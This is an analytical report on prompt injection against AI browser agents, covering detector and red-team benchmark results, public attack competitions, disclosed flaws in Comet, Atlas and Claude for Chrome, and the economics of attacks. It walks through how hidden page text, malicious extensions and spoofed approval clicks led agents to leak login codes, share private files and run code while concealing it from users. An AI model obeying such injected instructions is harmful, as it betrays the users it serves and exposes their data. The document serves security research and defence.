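The researchers also tested a detector they had built, which reads each page before the agent does. If it finds an injection, the agent sees only a notice that the page was blocked. They placed the detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and reran the same tasks.

| Attempts allowed | Success without detector | Success with detector | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
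| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

This detector reduced successful attacks by two-thirds when tested on only the original attacks, but by a tenth against an attacker with 64 attempts. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully report the larger reduction. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its safeguards when it moved from one set of browser attacks to the next, but in this comparison the model, tasks and detector stayed the same and only the attacker's persistence changed.

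The first row also shows a problem with multiplying the failure rates of separate defences. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried original injections. If its misses had been unrelated to which attacks worked on the model, the attack success rate would have fallen from 4.00% to about 0.2%. It fell only to 1.37%, about six times that figure. Part of the difference may come from attacks meant to disrupt the user's task, because blocking the page can also disrupt it. The rest arose because the attacks that worked on the model were also more likely than average to get past the detector.

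The detector also blocked 6.93% of harmless pages and reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

Users would have had trouble noticing the attacks that got through. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the protected agent also finished the user's task.

Other defences did no better against an attacker who understood them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agent type and defence. The defences included page scanners, warnings in the agent's instructions, and guards that check each action against the user's request. An automated attacker with up to ten rounds of feedback got the agent to complete a harmful action about 92% of the time on average.

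These were research defences, not the ones in commercial products. But a guard that compares an agent's actions with the user's request works on the same principle as Anthropic's action classifier. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a browser test in which the attacker could learn from that classifier's decisions.

### Hundreds of people competing for prizes

People may think of attacks that an automated attacker would miss. Gray Swan, the testing company whose attacks OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

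An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. If an agent forwarded private mail and then mentioned it, the attack would have counted as a failure, which makes this test stricter than most. Other conditions favored the participants, who could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch the result and try again.

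Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. But participants succeeded at least once in a much larger share of scenarios, 13 of 37 against Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a 0.5% success rate meant roughly 60 successes across those 13 scenarios.

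The competition covered coding agents, agents that call software tools, and computer-use agents. The computer-use part is the closest to a test of browser agents, because the models worked from screenshots of web pages such as booking systems and moderation dashboards. In that part, attacks worked 1.1% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Opus 4.5 was nearly twice its rate for tool use.

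For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks, even against Opus 4.5. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a participant could change a few words of a working attack and score again.

Anthropic later worked with Gray Swan on a smaller contest, a one-week bug bounty for invited experts. The system card for Sonnet 5 (June 2026) gives results for 11 new scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic reports that 0.19% of attacks succeeded against each of Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. In the computer-use scenarios, the rate was 0.07% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

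Gray Swan hid the models' names, so participants couldn't favour or avoid one company. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while the others ran in their normal configuration, with whatever protections that included, which if anything put Claude at a disadvantage.

The 0.19% and the 30.66% for the same model in *BrowseSafe++* measure different things. The bounty's rate divides successes by all attempts, including rough drafts, so an expert who finds a working attack after 500 failures has a success rate of only 0.2%. The rules lowered the rate further because each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, while failures had no such limit.

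Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 11 scenarios were broken for each model, which would have better shown what a determined attacker can do. Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-5.5 in both tests, but by very different margins. GPT-5.5's rate was 16 times Sonnet 5's in the bounty and about twice Sonnet 5's in the browser test.

### Which attacks worked on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two newer ones. Attacks that had beaten strong models usually worked on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 of these attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

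The researchers' explanation is that attacks on a well-trained model have to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share, while attacks on a poorly trained model can rely on cruder tricks. That is plausible, but participants could also have adapted a successful attack from one model to another, and 44 is a small sample.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points to the same asymmetry, which means the result of a fixed test can depend largely on the source of its attacks. A test built from attacks on Qwen3 VL would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though people broke Opus 4.5 in a third of the scenarios.

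Some attacks also worked across scenarios. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The researchers found five such templates, four of which each came from a single participant. A few skilled people can therefore account for much of the danger, and others can reuse their attacks.

### Fifteen tries from a fixed collection

Gray Swan, the US and UK government institutes and several AI companies, including Anthropic, built a benchmark from a later competition with 28 new scenarios. They kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. The system card for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports how often a single attack succeeded and how often at least one of 15 did. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services.

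| Model | One try | Within 15 tries | Formula's prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

One try against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. The smaller GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol, with attacks succeeding within 15 tries in 30.4% of cases for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. Opus 5 led only briefly, since Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 that September as its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

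These percentages apply only to this set of attacks. OpenAI later used a larger set from Gray Swan and measured 27.0% for Sol within 15 tries, compared with 20.0% on this set. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so each new try used a different attack but didn't build on earlier failures.

The last column comes from the formula for independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Sol, p is 0.031 and k is 15, which gives 37.6%, nearly twice the measured rate. (The prediction for Opus 5 is less reliable, because Anthropic rounded 0.2% so coarsely.)

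The formula predicts too much because scenarios differ in difficulty. The correct calculation applies it to each scenario separately, with that scenario's own chance pᵢ, and then takes the average:

success within k tries = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Suppose attacks work 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate for one try is 3.1%, as it was for Sol. Within 15 tries, the attacker breaks about 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 20% of all scenarios, which is close to Sol's measured rate. Even a thousand tries from the same collection couldn't raise the rate above 22%. Real scenarios don't divide so neatly, but any variation in success rates between scenarios makes the true rate lower than the formula's prediction.

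Anthropic's tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, show how large the effect can be. Shade had 200 tries in each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of tries succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use, so the formula predicts nearly the same result for both. But Shade broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only one of 14 computer-use scenarios, which accounted for all 15 or so successes in computer use.

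An older Gray Swan benchmark gave a similar result for Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attack, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred.

When the attacker learns from failure, the formula can also predict far too little. The table applies it to several of these tests.

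| Model and test | Rate for one try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, Shade, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5, *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95% |

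For GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, revision made later attack attempts much better than the original, and this outweighed the differences in difficulty between tasks. For Sonnet 5, the differences in difficulty mattered more, and its failures were concentrated on tasks that were hard for every model to defend. The attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those it succeeded against all seven models.

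Testers therefore can't calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from a single-try rate, or the reverse, so they have to measure the persistent attacker's rate directly. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, does this by reporting the share of scenarios broken at each number of attempts.

Uneven difficulty lowers the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once against a particular target, but it doesn't change the expected number of successes. If 0.2% of encounters with an attack end in a hijacking, a thousand encounters will produce two hijackings on average, whether they are clustered or spread out.

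### Whether real attackers have it harder

Anthropic responds to results like these as it did to its browser tests, by arguing that real attackers don't know the target deployment and risk detection when they keep trying. In its system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it therefore calls the threat model in its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about the competition and call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

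How strong the argument is depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Not knowing the user's task seems to be a fairly small obstacle. CAISI's attacks worked on tasks and in settings that the red-teamers hadn't practised on, and the best template in the competition worked in half the scenarios. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this more directly in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, comparing attacks that a program had optimised for one known task with attacks it had optimised to work across many tasks. The general attacks did at least as well.

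Lack of access to the model is a much bigger obstacle. Hofer and colleagues also optimised attacks on small open models, which anyone can download, but those attacks didn't work on GPT-5. This fits the failure of the Qwen3 VL attacks against Opus 4.5. When the Hofer team's automated attacker could query GPT-5 itself and read its responses, it succeeded about 5% of the time. An attacker needs to practise on the target, and can do so with a browser agent on general sale by subscribing to it. Participants in Gray Swan's contests broke models whose names they couldn't see, so the attacker doesn't even need to know which model the agent uses.

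Attackers may sometimes need access only to a different agent from the one they target. Zhang and colleagues found that pages developed against one agent could also hijack others, without further changes to the pages.

An attacker can make all 64 attempts in a private account, with invented emails, and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's agent then receives only one attack. The argument about detection conflates practising an attack with using it. The company could still notice a customer who keeps attacking their own agent, which is worth monitoring for but isn't a dependable barrier. After his tests on Operator set off OpenAI's monitor, Rehberger waited a few days and carried on.

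Anthropic's reply is much stronger in arguing that an attack that worked once in the attacker's practice runs may fail against the victim. *BrowseSafe++* counts a task as lost as soon as any attempt succeeds, and doesn't report how often the winning version works when run again. In the competition, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the researchers repeated them on the same model, but a good many failed. If half of the winning attacks on Sonnet 5 worked a second time, the attacker's chance with a single delivered attack would be about 15% on the *BrowseSafe++* tasks, not 31%. It would probably be lower still if the victim had asked the agent for something else, or if the product's own safeguards were on.

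The competition's results also may not be an upper bound, because participants had more information than a real attacker would have, but not necessarily more time or money. They worked for three weeks for a share of $40,000, and successes were still accumulating at the same pace when the competition ended. A criminal group with a valuable target could spend longer.

CAISI's January 2025 test may have the most realistic design. Attackers practised on some tasks, and CAISI then measured how well their finished attacks worked on others. The attackers didn't know the exact scenario in advance, but they could practise, as any subscriber can. The resulting 81% success rate is far too old to apply to current agents. Anthropic and OpenAI could repeat the test on their present browser agents, keeping every safeguard on during both practice and testing and delivering each finished attack only once.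 This would show how much of the gap between fixed and adaptive test results remains when attackers don't know the target's exact scenario.

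## Flaws that outsiders found in released browser agents

Perplexity released Comet, a browser built around an AI agent, in July 2025, at first only to subscribers to its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list. Brave, which makes a rival browser, then showed that a comment on a public forum could hijack Comet. Perplexity made Comet free to everyone on 2 October, after Brave had shown this.

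Brave used hostile text on a web page, as do most published tests of browser agents. Many of the flaws that outsiders found later involved routes that these tests don't cover, including the address bar, other browser extensions and the agent's own approval buttons.

### Comet and the Reddit comment

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib (2025) of Brave, describes a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. The agent followed hidden instructions in a comment on the page. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the account. The attacker needed only a Reddit account. The user only had to be logged in to Gmail and click a button for a summary,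 a task that doesn't require access to email.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Perplexity said it had worked with Brave to repair the flaw, but Brave then added a note that Perplexity still hadn't "fully mitigated the kind of attack described here". Both may have been right, since a company can stop one version of an attack without stopping the others.

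Brave reported no victims. It was developing its own agent, so it had a commercial interest in finding fault with Comet, but it published enough detail for others to check its claims.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reported that Comet could also pick up instructions from screenshots, in text too faint for people to notice. According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Brave gave Perplexity notice of publication on 2 October, the day Comet became free to everyone, and published on 21 October.

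### Atlas in its first days

OpenAI launched Atlas on the same day. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company's head of security discussed prompt injection openly and said that a long-term goal was an agent users could trust with their browser. OpenAI had also learned from Comet's troubles. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

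Within days, the security company NeuralTrust had found a way to attack Atlas that those recommendations didn't cover. The Atlas address bar accepted both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. NeuralTrust showed that if text looked like a link but wasn't a valid address, Atlas could treat it as a request from the user. The attacker had to get the user to paste the text, which made the attack harder, but people often paste links. Training a model to distrust web pages didn't address this attack, because the text came through the address bar rather than from a page.

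Other researchers targeted the user's trust in the assistant. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes a malicious extension that displays a fake copy of the assistant's sidebar. The extension passes the user's questions to a real model and shows the answers, so the user has little reason to be suspicious when it eventually inserts bad advice. The user has to install the extension first. The attack doesn't involve the real agent, so measuring that agent's resistance would not detect the problem.

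In November 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated HashJack, an attack that places instructions after the hash sign in a link to a legitimate website, as TechRadar's *That's not very trendy of them* reported. Browsers don't send that part of an address to the site, so the site's owner can't see or remove the instructions. Anthropic had included web addresses in its small test of browser-specific attacks that August, but a test set of hostile emails and comments would miss attacks hidden in addresses.

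### How an agent can undo the same-origin policy

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy since 1995. An origin is roughly one website, defined by the protocol, host name and port in its address. The policy stops a script on one origin from reading or changing a page on another, even if one page is embedded in the other. This is why people can log in to a bank in one tab and open a disreputable site in the next.

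The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages but not the user, who can read an account number in one tab and type it into another. A browser agent has much the same powers as the user. When it reads a bank's page, the text enters its context, which may already contain instructions from a disreputable site. If the agent follows them and types the account number into a form on that site, the browser treats this as ordinary reading and typing. Comet did this when it copied a login code from Gmail to Reddit. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the problem to inadequate controls on data flowing between trust zones.

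Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two University of Washington researchers, tested seven products in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They built test pages, some of which embedded a page from another site, and checked by hand what each agent could read and do. The table shows three of the results and lists Atlas twice because its agent mode behaves differently.

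| Product | Read an embedded page from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page itself asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
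| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An attacker needs all three abilities to steal data this way. Only Atlas in agent mode had them all, and the researchers got it to copy data between sites, both from an embedded page to the page around it and from the surrounding page to the embedded one. The second direction is more worrying because many sensitive pages carry advertisements, and a malicious advertisement could try to steal data from the page around it. Sites with private data mostly block unrelated sites from embedding them, which limits the first.

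Claude, Gemini and Comet met the other conditions but refused to follow the page's instructions. The researchers hadn't tried hard to persuade them. In their basic test, they asked the agent to do what the page instructed, which is a crude attack but also gives the attacker more help than a real user would. For these three products, the study shows what a successful injection could reach, but not that one would succeed.

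The change in the barrier between sites still matters. In an ordinary browser, the policy blocks every attempt by one site to read another, but in the four permissive agents that protection depends entirely on the model's resistance to injection. If 1% of injections succeed, one attack in a hundred gets past the barrier.

Most injection tests don't measure whether an attacker can make an agent move data between sites. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that earlier attacks mainly targeted individual pages, and it introduces a benchmark in which an automated attacker revises a page's text to cause such transfers.

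Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that Claude for Chrome and Atlas in agent mode would read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Because Claude for Chrome is an extension with access to every site, it could also run its own code inside any page, and their plain-language summary warns particularly against it for this reason. Even the more cautious products were inconsistent. Copilot in Edge, for example, ignored embedded pages but freely read other open tabs.

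Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack, and Anthropic didn't reply. Perplexity also declined it, according to a later account from the University of Washington. Microsoft had partly funded the work through gifts, a possible conflict of interest because Edge came out among the safer products, although Firefox and Brave did too. The researchers used invented data and involved no real users.

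### Extensions that speak for the user

Extensions are small programs, such as ad blockers, that people add to their browsers. Claude for Chrome is an extension that accepts some messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, where other extensions can also run scripts. In 2026 researchers repeatedly found that it checked which site a message came from but not whether the site's own code or another extension had sent it.

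The browser security company LayerX reported the best-known case, ClaudeBleed, in April. An extension with no special permissions could send Claude any instruction as if it came from Anthropic's site. LayerX used this to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider and copy code from a private GitHub repository. It also made Claude email a summary of the user's last five messages to an outsider and delete the evidence. The extension's script approved Claude's requests for confirmation. Claude still refused some actions, such as sharing certain company files, until LayerX changed the labels on the page to make sharing look harmless.

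Better resistance to instructions in page text would have done little to stop this attack, because Claude received the attacker's instruction as a request from its user. The action classifier in Anthropic's later auto mode could have similar trouble, because it checks Claude's actions against the user's request, and in this attack the attacker writes that request.

Anthropic's May update to Claude's Chrome extension added approval steps, but LayerX bypassed them by starting a session in the mode that lets the extension act without asking. Anthropic did not comment for CyberScoop's article *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*. The company then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

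In July another company, Manifold Security, published a way to trigger those tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). A second extension could fake the user's click on any of the nine, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar. In the default mode the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) warns that an attacker could also have Claude send emails. That seems to overstate the risk from the three Google tasks, which only read data as The Hacker News describes them. The Hacker News report also doesn't show the data reaching an attacker. Anthropic's restriction had therefore reduced the danger considerably, but the fake click worked with every model Manifold tried, because the fault was in Claude's extension.

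An earlier flaw in the same product didn't need a second extension. Loading a malicious page was enough to send Claude a prompt through a web address that the extension trusted, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Anthropic has patched this flaw.

Other companies' products had the same problem. In September 2026, the computer security company Forever Security presented an extension that could reach the built-in AI in five products (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). The extension needed two common permissions. It could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. It couldn't control Chrome's own agent, but it could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. Comet was the most exposed, because the extension could also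 read files and list the sites that the user had visited.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, before Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 published it, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings for the other three products rely on Forever Security's account, though all five companies paid the firm a bounty. The bounties are a poor guide to severity, because Microsoft paid $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600 for flaws that gave the same ability to control the agent.

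### How new functions widen the attack surface

Each function that a developer adds can give attackers a new place to put instructions, or give a hijacked agent a new action to take. In March 2025 OpenAI let some developers build Operator's model into their own software. Operator had worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, but developers could now connect the same model to a desktop and its files and programs. In a note on the change, OpenAI acknowledged the added risk of giving the model access to local operating systems, and described further red-teaming and new checks for injections. It also warned that the model was less reliable outside the browser, and recommended human oversight. The model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use.

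The change also shifted some of the responsibility to developers. Where Operator's monitor would have paused the task, OpenAI's service now returned a warning, which the developer's program had to acknowledge before continuing. OpenAI told developers to pass these warnings on to the user, but a careless developer could write a program that acknowledged them all automatically. The rates OpenAI had published in January don't apply to such a program, even though it runs on the same model.

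An added function can extend an attack from the browser to the rest of the computer. Forever Security found that a browser extension could do this through Anthropic's Dispatch, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computers, but it also accepted tasks from an ordinary session on claude.ai. In Forever Security's test, an extension asked Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package, but a follow-up message in the user's name persuaded it. The extension clicked the approval buttons itself because they appeared on the web page it controlled. The package then opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run something worse.

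The attack required a malicious or compromised extension, a user signed in to both the website and the desktop app with Dispatch turned on, and a computer that was awake. Forever Security says the same method could reach a second computer on the same account, such as a work laptop, but didn't demonstrate it. Anthropic closed Dispatch to new users and, according to the researchers, plans to retire it. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman objects that two other Claude features let a website direct an agent on the user's computer in the same way. He hasn't yet published a test of those features.

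An agent's attack surface can grow faster than its list of functions, because an attacker can combine any source of instructions with any action. An agent that reads three kinds of source (web pages, emails and documents) and can take four kinds of action has 3 × 4 = 12 combinations. Adding one source and one action gives 4 × 5 = 20, so a test set that covered every combination before the update now covers 60%. Not all combinations are equally dangerous, and one good safeguard may cover many, but the old tests don't show whether the eight new ones are safe.

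Few people think of an agent's memory as a source of information. Several agents in the Washington study mixed information from different sites in their saved conversations, so a false telephone number from a fake bank site could resurface weeks later as the answer to an innocent question, even without an injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists four kinds of attack that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026, including poisoned memory and the fake clicks on Claude for Chrome.

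Flaws in this wider surface can also last longer than weaknesses to particular phrases. OpenAI once updated Operator's monitor against new attacks in a day, while the three flaws in Anthropic's products took longer to fix.

| Flaw | Reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBleed | 27 April 2026 | Partial fix after 9 days |
| Fake clicks on fixed tasks | 21 May 2026 | Not fixed after 54 days |
| Dispatch | 14 May 2026 | Still exploitable after 174 days, according to the researchers |

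In all three cases, Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the underlying problem. This suggests that the company was good at finding flaws through internal testing but rather poor at fixing them.

### Possibility and frequency

These demonstrations prove only that an attack can work. The researchers chose the targets and conditions, published what succeeded and rarely reported how many attempts failed. LayerX and Forever Security sell products that protect against the dangers they describe. None of the disclosures covered here reported a real victim. The growing number of disclosures doesn't prove that agents are getting less safe, since more researchers are now looking.

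The objection is strongest for attacks that depend on the model's judgement, because one successful theft through Atlas is compatible with a success rate of 90% or 2%. The objection is weaker for a software flaw like the fake click, which should work nearly every time the conditions hold. The risk then depends on how often they hold, which for the extension attacks means how often people install malicious extensions.

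Malicious extensions get into users' browsers fairly often. Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025) describes an extension with more than six million users that collected conversations from ten AI services, including Claude. Another group spent seven years building up legitimate extensions before adding malicious code through updates. Claude in Chrome has passed seven million downloads, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame*. If one download in 1,000 shared a browser with a malicious extension that could reach claude.ai, about 7,000 people would meet the main condition for an attack like ClaudeBleed. That proportion is a guess. Some of those extensions could read the user's mail directly, without going through Claude, so ClaudeBleed adds most to the danger from extensions that otherwise have little access.

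Demonstrations with ordinary web content are harder to quantify. In June 2026 LayerX built a page with a game that rewarded wrong answers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six agents, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension, came to treat their rules as part of the fiction and copied out the contents of a harmless dummy file that appeared to hold login credentials. OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and LayerX says Anthropic's patch failed. Three smaller companies didn't respond.

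That August, Zenity Labs used emails, calendar invitations and links to hijack five agents, including Atlas and Claude in Chrome, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Callahan reports in Forkast that some of the agents' makers declined to issue a patch.

Anthropic's own tests that month put the success rate for its newest models at 0.3% or less with safeguards on. The two results don't necessarily conflict, even if Zenity faced the same safeguards, because Anthropic averaged over a set of attacks while Zenity needed only one that worked. A demonstration can reveal a kind of attack that the set lacks, but judging how easily that attack succeeds requires counting attempts.

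The companies could count real attempts to exploit some of these flaws. Browsers mark script-generated clicks, and Manifold's proposed fix is to reject marked clicks. If Anthropic also counted the marked clicks its extension received, it would learn how often anyone had tried the attack on its users.

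## Whether attackers try harder as more people use an agent

A browser agent with a thousand users is a poor target for most criminals. An attacker needs time, and probably a subscription, to find an injection that works on the current version, and then has few people to use it on. The same work pays better when millions of people use the agent, because one planted page can reach many more users' agents. Attackers may therefore try harder as an agent becomes popular, which would raise the risk to each user.

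In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost about the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require work on each victim. An injection on a public page is therefore a scalable attack. The rewards of a scalable attack grow in proportion to its reach and the costs grow more slowly, so "you attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

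### The break-even number of users

An attack starts to pay when the number of users exceeds

N* = F / (e × p × (g − w))

Here F is the cost of developing the attack, e is the share of users whose agents encounter it before someone removes it, and p is its success rate against those agents. The attacker gains g on average from each hijacking and spends w to turn it into money, for instance by searching stolen email. If w is larger than g, the attack loses money no matter how many people use the agent.

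Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop, 1% of users' agents encounter it, and each hijacking earns the attacker $100 after expenses. If the attack hijacks 1% of the agents that encounter it, the attacker breaks even at one million users.

| Users | Success rate | Expected income before development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | 11.2% | $112 |
| 1 million | 1% | $10,000 |
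| 10 million | 1% | $100,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | $10,000 |

With these invented figures, nobody would attack a pilot of 1,000 users for money, even if every injection worked. Gaining users can also cancel out better defences, because the attacker's income stays the same if a company cuts the injection success rate to a tenth but gains ten times as many users.

The development cost could fall a lot, because attackers can copy injections published by researchers, and Google expects them to automate more of the work with AI agents. If the cost fell to $100, the attack in the example would break even at 10,000 users.

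Targeted attacks are an exception, because one rich victim could cover the whole cost of the attack. People who pay $200 a month for an AI subscription are probably worth more to a thief than the average internet user. But Herley points out that a targeted attacker needs to be able to see who the valuable victims are. An outsider would have had trouble finding out who was in a pilot.

### When malware writers turned to the Mac

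Criminals once largely ignored Apple's computers and wrote malware for Windows. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) used game theory to predict when this would change. According to Computerwoche, the model depended on two quantities, the market share of the dominant system and the effectiveness of its defences.

A simple version of the calculation gives the same threshold as O'Donnell's. Suppose that Macs have no antivirus protection and that antivirus software stops a share d of attacks on Windows. If the Mac's market share is m, an attacker can reach a share m of all computers by attacking Macs, or (1 − m)(1 − d) by attacking Windows. The two are equal at

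m* = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

With d at 80%, the threshold is one in six, or about 16.7%.

Attackers arrived sooner than that. In 2012, when Apple's market share was only 11%, the Flashback trojan infected more than 650,000 Macs, according to The Conversation. *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, a post on the forum Slashdot, reports O'Donnell's explanation that he may have underestimated Windows antivirus software. In an article carried by MacSurfer, a journalist recalculated the threshold using a detection rate of 93%, the worst result in a then-recent antivirus test, which lowered it to 6.5%.

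The second assumption does not fully fix the model, because Apple had passed 6.5% years before the attacks. They came earlier than the model predicted under the first assumption and later than it predicted under the second. Apple's market share was also uncertain. Engadget (2011) cites web traffic from February 2011 that put it between 11.7 and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. A commentator for SecurityBrief UK had already objected to using game theory to justify "an arbitrary figure".

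O'Donnell admitted that the model was simplified. It left out the cost of switching targets, which may explain why attackers took so long to target the Mac. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows but had to build their own tools for the Mac. The model correctly predicted that criminals would eventually find the Mac worth attacking, but it predicted the timing poorly.

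A criminal's main alternative to attacking browser agents is to deceive people directly. O'Donnell's malware writers had to choose between Windows and Mac, because a program written for Windows doesn't run on a Mac. A scammer can target people and agents with the same page, since adding a hidden instruction for agents takes almost no extra work.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" to people at a fake discount and also contained 24 injections meant to get an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. If attackers mostly add injections to scams they already run, they may not wait until an agent has a large market share before targeting it.

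### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many neglect basic security. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain this by arguing that an attacker who targets a whole population must profit on average, not just from the easiest victims. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts they would open are worth. Many attacks are therefore unprofitable overall, even though they would be profitable against plenty of individual victims.

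*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that trying to stop every possible attack is the wrong approach to ordinary cybercrime, because criminals have limited gains and need methods that scale. This is a good reply to Willison's view that an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that work and use them repeatedly, since those attacks have to be worth the effort of finding them.

Attackers also waste effort on people who have nothing worth taking. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, shows that as good victims become rarer, attackers can profitably reach a much smaller share of them. For example, if one hijacked inbox in 100 contains something worth $500, the average gain is $5 per inbox. An attacker who must pay someone $10 to search each inbox will lose money however many inboxes they hijack.

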